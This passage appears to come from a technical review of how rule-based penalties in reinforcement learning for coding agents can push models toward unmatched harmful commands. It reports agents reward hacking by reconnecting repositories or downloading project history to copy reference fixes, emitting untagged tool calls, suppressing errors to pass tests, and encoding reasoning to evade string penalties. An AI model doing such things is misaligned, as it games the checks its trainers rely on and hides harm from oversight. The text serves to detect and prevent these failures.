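Both production reports describe their penalties, but neither gives their sizes or isolates the effect of these rules. The reports are mainly useful as evidence of what developers consider practical. A program can recognise most of the penalised faults, such as a missing parameter, from the text with few errors. Neither report lists destructive commands among the faults it penalises.

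### Penalty size and rule error

None of these projects varies both the size of a penalty and the error rate of its rule, although the window for $L$ depends on both. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of a length check that makes no errors. The KwaiKAT Team found faults in its sandbox that affected about 16% of attempts, and training collapses became roughly ten times rarer after repairs brought the rate of wrong feedback below 2%. This shows that wrong rewards can do a lot of damage, but the faults also broke the agent's tools and test results, so the figures can't be applied to a faulty pattern rule.

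Li and Shi replaced a rule with a judging model that caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. In three runs with a small model, violations fell to 0.38 per episode with the rule but stayed at 0.94 with the judge. Task success was 0.33 with the rule and zero with the judge. A frozen copy of the judge also failed, so they conclude that the false positives were to blame. But freezing the judge rules out only one other explanation, and task success with the rule varied widely. Its mean of 0.33 and standard deviation of 0.47 are what one fully successful run and two complete failures would give.

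A simple, direct test would take a rule with reliable verdicts, flip a random share of them, say 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and train a model at each level with penalties of 0.05, 0.2 and 1. Each run should record violations, task success and how often the model still uses the harmless commands that were wrongly flagged. Random flips would still be less harmful than the errors of a real regex, which repeatedly affect the same commands.

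## How training moves models to commands no rule matches

When a penalty makes a forbidden command less likely, other actions become more likely. Some are safe, but others can be commands that have the same harmful effect and match no rule. The split between the two depends on how often the model used each action before training and how much reward each one now receives.

### How a penalty redistributes probability

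Many trainers also penalise the policy for drifting from the model that training started with. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, for example, include such a penalty in the reward for their coding agents. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the starting probability of action $a$, $r(a)$ its average reward and $b$ the weight of the drift penalty. The trainer then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; b \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

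The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $r(a) - b \ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ must have the same value for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives the best policy:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/b}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_0(a')\, e^{r(a')/b}}$$

Each action's weight is its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward.

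Suppose an agent starts with a 20% chance of handling a step with a harmful command that the rule matches, a 1% chance of using an equivalent command that the rule misses, and a 79% chance of taking a safe action. Success adds 1 to the reward, a match subtracts 1, and $b$ is 0.1.

If all three options always succeed, the matched command earns 0 and the other two earn 1. Their weights are 0.20, $0.01 \times e^{10} \approx 220$ and $0.79 \times e^{10} \approx 17{,}400$. The matched command's probability falls almost to zero, and the unmatched command's rises only from 1% to 1.25%.

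If the safe action succeeds only half the time, its average reward is 0.5 and its weight drops to $0.79 \times e^{5} \approx 117$. The unmatched command still has a weight of 220, so it now accounts for about 65% of the agent's choices:

| | Matched harmful command | Unmatched harmful command | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| All succeed equally, with the penalty | 0.001% | 1.25% | 98.7% |
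| Safe action succeeds half the time, no penalty | 92.9% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Safe action succeeds half the time, with the penalty | 0.06% | 65.2% | 34.7% |

The penalty helps somewhat in the last case, because without it the agent would choose a harmful command 97.5% of the time. But a trainer who counted only matches would see almost no violations and might conclude that the problem was solved. Although nobody changed the rule, its recall fell from 95% before training to about 0.1% afterwards.

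A larger penalty wouldn't help. The ratio of the unmatched command to the safe action is

$$\frac{\pi(\text{unmatched})}{\pi(\text{safe})} = \frac{0.01}{0.79}\, e^{g/b}$$

where $g$ is how much more often the harmful command succeeds. The size of the penalty doesn't appear in this ratio. What matters is $g$:

| Advantage in success rate, $g$ | Share of the unmatched command after training |
|---|---|
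| 0 | 1.25% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 8.6% |
| 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 65% |

The danger is therefore greatest when breaking the rule helps with the task. For the outcome-neutral rules that Li and Shi recommend, $g$ is zero, so the unmatched command gains almost nothing.

A weaker drift penalty makes the shift steeper. With $b = 0.05$, an advantage of 0.2 brings the unmatched command to 41%. Some large training runs have no drift penalty. For example, the objective in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models trained mostly on coding tasks, does not include one. As $b$ approaches zero, the best policy chooses only the action with the highest reward.

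This shift can happen without the model intending to deceive or even knowing that a rule exists. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight happens to use the unmatched command and succeeds, while the other seven fail. The optimiser raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the command.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough, but a real run may stop well before that. It also treats the three actions as unrelated, whereas in a neural network a penalty on one command can make similar commands less likely. For example, Yu's model broke fewer rules on office tasks after training only on banking and travel. The formula is best read as a warning about what the reward favours, and how far a particular model follows it has to be measured.

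### Tool calls without the tag

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) wanted agents to refuse malicious requests without calling any tool, so they penalised every output that contained the tag for a tool call. With that reward alone, the model still tried to call tools but left out the tag. They then trained a classifier to recognise refusals, and the final reward requires both a clear refusal and no tool call.

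An attempt without the tag would probably have run nothing in the training environment, so the immediate harm was small. But if the model is later used with another harness, the same text could be a valid tool call. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* lists JSON, XML-style, Python-style and TypeScript-style formats for tool calls, and notes that users often define their own.

The observation doesn't establish that the penalty caused the untagged calls. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for training coding agents, describes a similar symptom in a run that collapsed for other reasons. The average attempt shrank from 18.9 turns to about one. In a typical late attempt, the model made no tool call and wrote its shell commands as code blocks in ordinary text. A trainer who finds commands outside the expected format should therefore compare how often they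 appear with and without the penalty.

The classifier misses some cases too, but it covers many more forms than a search for one tag because it judges what the reply means. It also gives the model a positive target, since the combined reward requires an actual refusal and not just the absence of the tag.

### Missing reasoning

A model can also respond to safety rules by dropping something useful that no rule requires. Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 from the reward when the reasoning before the final response is empty, because the policy may skip its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety constraints. An attempt with no reasoning and a perfect rubric score of 1 therefore gets a reward of 0.4.

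This patch is itself a pattern rule that checks whether the reasoning is empty, so a single uninformative sentence would pass. A stricter rule could require a minimum length, but the model could then learn to pad its reasoning.

The same reward also gives agents an incentive to run out of tokens. An attempt that does so receives a fixed −0.5, while a finished attempt can score as low as −1 on the rubric, or −1.6 with empty reasoning. An agent heading for −0.8 would score higher if it kept writing until it reached the limit. Trainers can find such incentives before training by listing the ways an attempt can end and comparing the worst score for each. Here, setting the score for unfinished attempts below −1.6 would remove the incentive.

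### New routes to the reference fix

During Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, copying a project's published fix was forbidden but would pass the hidden tests. As a standard precaution, the developers removed remotes (links to online copies), branches and tags from each repository.

Later in training, some agents began reconnecting the local repository to its online copy, and others began downloading the project's history with general network tools. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says these behaviours emerged as the model became more capable and that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had reported them before. This fits the formula, because copying a fix for a hard bug succeeds far more often than writing one.

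The developers kept the network open because agents need it for legitimate work, and added their rule to block repository links and network keywords. They then inspected trajectories by hand and concluded that reward hacking had been "effectively eliminated".

Such an inspection is better evidence than a drop in the rule's own matches, because a person who reads a whole attempt can recognise a copied fix even if the agent obtained it in a way nobody anticipated. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many attempts were read, how the developers chose them and which stage of training they came from, and the report gives none of these details. If inspectors read 300 randomly chosen attempts and found no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. They could also fail to notice that an agent had opened a leftover copy of the fix among hundreds of ordinary files. A clean sample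 from one stage is also weak evidence about a later stage, when the model may have found another route.

The rule also worked differently from a penalty, because a block doesn't lower the score. In the three-option example, suppose the agent switches to the safe action after its matched command is blocked, and then succeeds half the time. The formula then gives 8% for the matched command, 60% for the unmatched one and 32% for the safe action. The agent still tries the blocked command fairly often because it loses almost nothing by doing so, and the unmatched command is nearly as common as under the penalty.

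A block can even speed up the search for alternatives, because the agent learns at once that a command failed and can try another in the same attempt. With a penalty, the model has to discover the alternative across many attempts. But a mistaken block does little damage, and its message can direct the agent back to permitted work. Qwen3-Coder-Next's rule probably succeeded because it was broad. Many commands that fetch a project's code contain both a link to the project and the name of a network tool, so the rule missed few of the model's usual alternatives.

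### The missing controlled experiment

These cases were observed in training runs that changed for many reasons at once. No published experiment appears to train a model against a regex on shell commands and measure how often it switches to equivalent commands the regex doesn't match. The closest, *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), penalised forbidden strings in a model's written reasoning and found that models can learn to encode the reasoning instead.

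A direct test for commands would need a task where a harmful effect, such as deleting a protected file, makes success easier. One group of models would train without a penalty, a second with a penalty on commands that match a regex covering most forms of the deletion, and a third with a penalty on the deletion itself. The experimenter would vary both the size of the penalty and how much the deletion helps. If the formula predicts behaviour well, deletions the regex misses should rise sharply as the deletion becomes more helpful, and hardly change with the size of the penalty. If penalties generalise well across equivalent commands, those deletions should fall along with the ones the regex matches.

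### How to detect the shift

The most direct check compares the rule's match rate with the rate of the harmful effect, which the harness can measure with file comparisons and logs. Suppose a trainer samples 1,000 attempts at three points in training:

| Training step | Attempts that the rule matched | Attempts with the harmful effect | Attempts with both | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 105 | 95 | 90% |
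| 100 | 40 | 70 | 36 | 51% |
| 200 | 5 | 60 | 3 | 5% |

Matches fell by 95%, but harmful attempts fell by only 43%. Falling recall is the clearest sign that the model has moved to unmatched commands. If the model had stopped doing harm, both counts would have fallen by about the same proportion and recall would have stayed near 90%. The trainer also needs the absolute number of harmful attempts, because recall can also fall when the model drops the matched commands and keeps using the unmatched ones at their old rate.

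When there is no good effect check, the trainer can leave some rules out of the reward. Suppose there are rules for ten groups of commands that all delete files. The reward penalises matches for seven groups, and the harness counts matches for the other three without penalising them. If the model uses the three unpenalised groups less as well, it has probably learned to avoid deletion in general. If it uses them more, it has learned to avoid particular commands.

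The held-back rules should cover different programs or methods. If they cover only the same options in another order, they will match less often simply because the commands they cover look so much like the penalised ones. A pilot is the best place for this test, in containers where deletions do no lasting damage, because the model can use the unpenalised commands freely. The final run can then penalise all ten groups, but after that none of them can serve as an independent test.

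The third method is to read successful attempts that no rule matched. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on several kinds of task together and found that the agents copied reference code left in the environment. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at building new software features, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. At those rates, a reader would have to read 23 random attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, but only six successful ones.

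A sudden jump in success on a task that the model had never solved is worth checking first, because it may be either a real improvement or a newly found shortcut. Du and colleagues' monitoring tool shows each task's success rate next to the individual attempts, which makes such jumps easy to find and inspect.

Language models can do part of the reading. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a paper on a training framework from Microsoft and several universities, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search recorded attempts for problems and found several examples of reward hacking. The trainer should still read some of the attempts that the AI reader passed, because it can miss problems just as a rule can.

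### Adding more rules

Once a trainer has found an unmatched command, the obvious response is to write a rule for it. In the three-option example, suppose new rules raise the share of harmful commands that the trainer can match before training, while the total stays at 21%:

| Unmatched share before training | Recall before training | Harmful share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 65% |
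| 0.1% | 99.5% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 2% |

New rules help, but they need extremely high recall when the harmful command doubles the chance of success. A test set of a few hundred commands can't distinguish 99.5% recall from 99.95%. Rare commands also matter more in large runs. Xiaomi collects about 25,000 attempts per training step, so a command with a 0.01% chance per attempt would appear two or three times per step on average, and the optimiser could begin to reinforce it.

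Some trainers add penalties during the run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies this method to counselling and creative writing, where a judging model looks for faults such as dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles. The first counselling penalty was added at step 5 and another at step 15. The method can also drop a penalty and bring it back later. The researchers track the share of attempts that contain each fault over 200 steps, then compare the final rates on held-out prompts with those of a model trained without the penalties.

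Tracking each penalty separately would be just as useful for command rules, because a combined violation rate can fall while one fault returns. But these rates cover only faults already identified, so they don't measure how often the model has found a new one.

Adding a penalty may also fail for a fault that a program can detect reliably. Zhang and colleagues found that their judging model was too lenient about broken tool calls in office tasks. One attempt received the full reward of 1 even though the parser had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. Training collapsed soon afterwards, and they tried a series of repairs:

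1. They subtracted 0.1 per format error, but never let the reward fall below zero. Performance degraded again by step 146.
2. They halved the response budget and cut the limit on turns from 150 to 50. Training collapsed again by step 187.
3. They ended an attempt with a reward of zero at the first malformed call. Training then stayed stable until at least step 270.

Each repair kept the earlier ones, so the sequence doesn't isolate the effect of the last change. But the first repair had an obvious weakness, because it floored the reward at zero. Once an attempt had lost its whole reward, further errors carried no penalty, and a successful attempt could lose at most 1 however many errors it contained.

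### Removing the opportunity

The alternative is to change the environment so that the forbidden action no longer helps. In the three-option example, suppose the harmful commands work by fetching a published fix, and the trainer removes every route to it. An agent that tries one of these commands gains nothing from it and then succeeds half the time, just as it would with the safe action. All three options now have the same reward, so training leaves their shares at 20%, 1% and 79%. The agent still tries to fetch the fix in 21% of cases, but it never gets it. This works whether or not a rule matches the command, because the trainer doesn't need to recognise how the agent wrote it.

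Du and colleagues measured how common several shortcuts were before they introduced defences. The incidence was 4.6% to 20.5% for reading the project's history, 2.4% to 19.4% for editing test files, and 1.9% for downloading the reference fix. Some of the history reading was probably honest debugging. Du and colleagues responded to all three shortcuts by changing the environment.

He and colleagues observed four routes to the reference source: the project's history, command-line downloads, the Python package manager and Python's own networking libraries. A text rule would have to recognise the relevant commands for each route. He and colleagues covered all four with two changes to the environment. They hid the history from the agent and disabled git, and they limited network connections to a list of approved services.

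Projects differ in how much they remove:

| System | Project history | Network | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Removes remotes, branches and tags | Stays open, with a blocking rule on calls | – |
| Du and colleagues | Leaves a single commit, and restores the rest for grading | Firewall that the agent can't modify | Withholds tests until grading and reverts edits to them |
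| He and colleagues | Hides all history and disables git | Allows only listed services | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Removes history that exposes fixes | – | Removes leftover copies of the code and protects test files |
| Xiaomi | Keeps commits up to the task's starting point | Isolates containers | Cleans caches and build leftovers |

Xiaomi's treatment of git history is the most precise, because an agent can still use old commits to find out when a bug appeared. The designs of Du and colleagues and He and colleagues prevent this, though Song and colleagues' experiment with blocked git commands suggests the loss may be small on common repair benchmarks. Restricting the network takes more preparation, because the trainer has to supply in advance whatever a legitimate solution needs. Xiaomi keeps third-party packages in the container so that agents can rebuild projects offline, and Du and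 colleagues include the test dependencies in the task image. These measures weaken the argument that agents need an open network during training, though agents trained offline get no practice in finding documentation or new packages online.

Models can still improve under such restrictions. He and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with these safeguards, and its score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 41.8% to 56.4%. They didn't train a comparable model without them, so it's unclear whether the safeguards slowed learning.

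### Searching for leaks before training

Network restrictions don't help when the answer is already on the machine. Zhang and colleagues found reference code in build folders, package archives and installed copies of the project. Xiaomi traced some leaks to how it had prepared the tasks. Building a project with the fix in place can leave logs or compiled files that reveal the fix, even after it is removed from the source code.

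Xiaomi therefore had a separate "hack agent" search each environment before any training began. The company gave the agent examples of cheating from early experiments and told it to check known ways to cheat and look for new ones. The agent found many that had not appeared in training and that the existing clean-up didn't cover. Xiaomi fixed these, ran the agent again and found more weaknesses. It repeated this until the agent could no longer exploit any environment.

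This search addresses the main weakness of a list of known commands because the agent looks for any way to get the answer. Success is easy to verify because the agent either obtains the fix or doesn't. But a failed search shows only that this agent found nothing with the effort it spent. A policy may find more as it improves over billions of tokens of training, so Xiaomi kept auditing attempts during the run.

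When an audit of a coding attempt confirms that the model relied on a leaked answer, Xiaomi's grader changes the attempt's reward to zero before it computes the group mean. Suppose four of 16 attempts pass, and one of the four cheated. Without the correction, the group mean is 0.25 and the cheating attempt has an advantage of +0.75. With the correction, the mean falls to 0.1875 and the cheating attempt's advantage becomes −0.1875, the same as for an honest failure. The advantage of each of the three honest successes rises from +0.75 to +0.8125. The correction removes the gain from cheating without adding a penalty, so an attempt wrongly flagged as cheating gets the same reward as one that failed its tests.

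The share of attempts with confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout the final run of both models. That is low compared with the figures from Du and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, although the tasks, models and definitions differ. With 25,000 attempts per step, it still allows up to 500 confirmed cases per step. The same grader is used to set the reward and to count the cheating. If the model found a way to cheat that the grader didn't detect, training would reinforce it and the measured share would stay low, just as the match rate stays low when a model switches to a command that no rule matches.

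### Where removal stops working

Closing the routes to a published fix doesn't stop a model from gaming the tests in other ways. Xiaomi trained models with and without a grader that compares attempts and examines the quality of each solution. Without the grader, models under pressure to pass tests increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed input checks and changed settings only for the evaluation. An environment can't rule out such changes because the agent has to be able to edit the code, so Xiaomi relied on the grader.

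Du and colleagues also caution that their defences cover the shortcuts they observed and aren't guaranteed to stop others. Their list is based on attempts by particular models, so a more capable model may find shortcuts that those models never used.

Removal works best when legitimate work doesn't need the forbidden capability. An agent can repair a bug without seeing the future fix, so the trainer can remove the fix. But repairing a broken installation often requires deleting files, so the trainer has to leave deletion available. The trainer can make particular files read-only, but an agent trained only with that protection has no reason to learn which files to spare. On a user's machine without the protection, a command to delete those files may succeed. For actions like deletion, the trainer still needs a penalty based on which files were actually lost.
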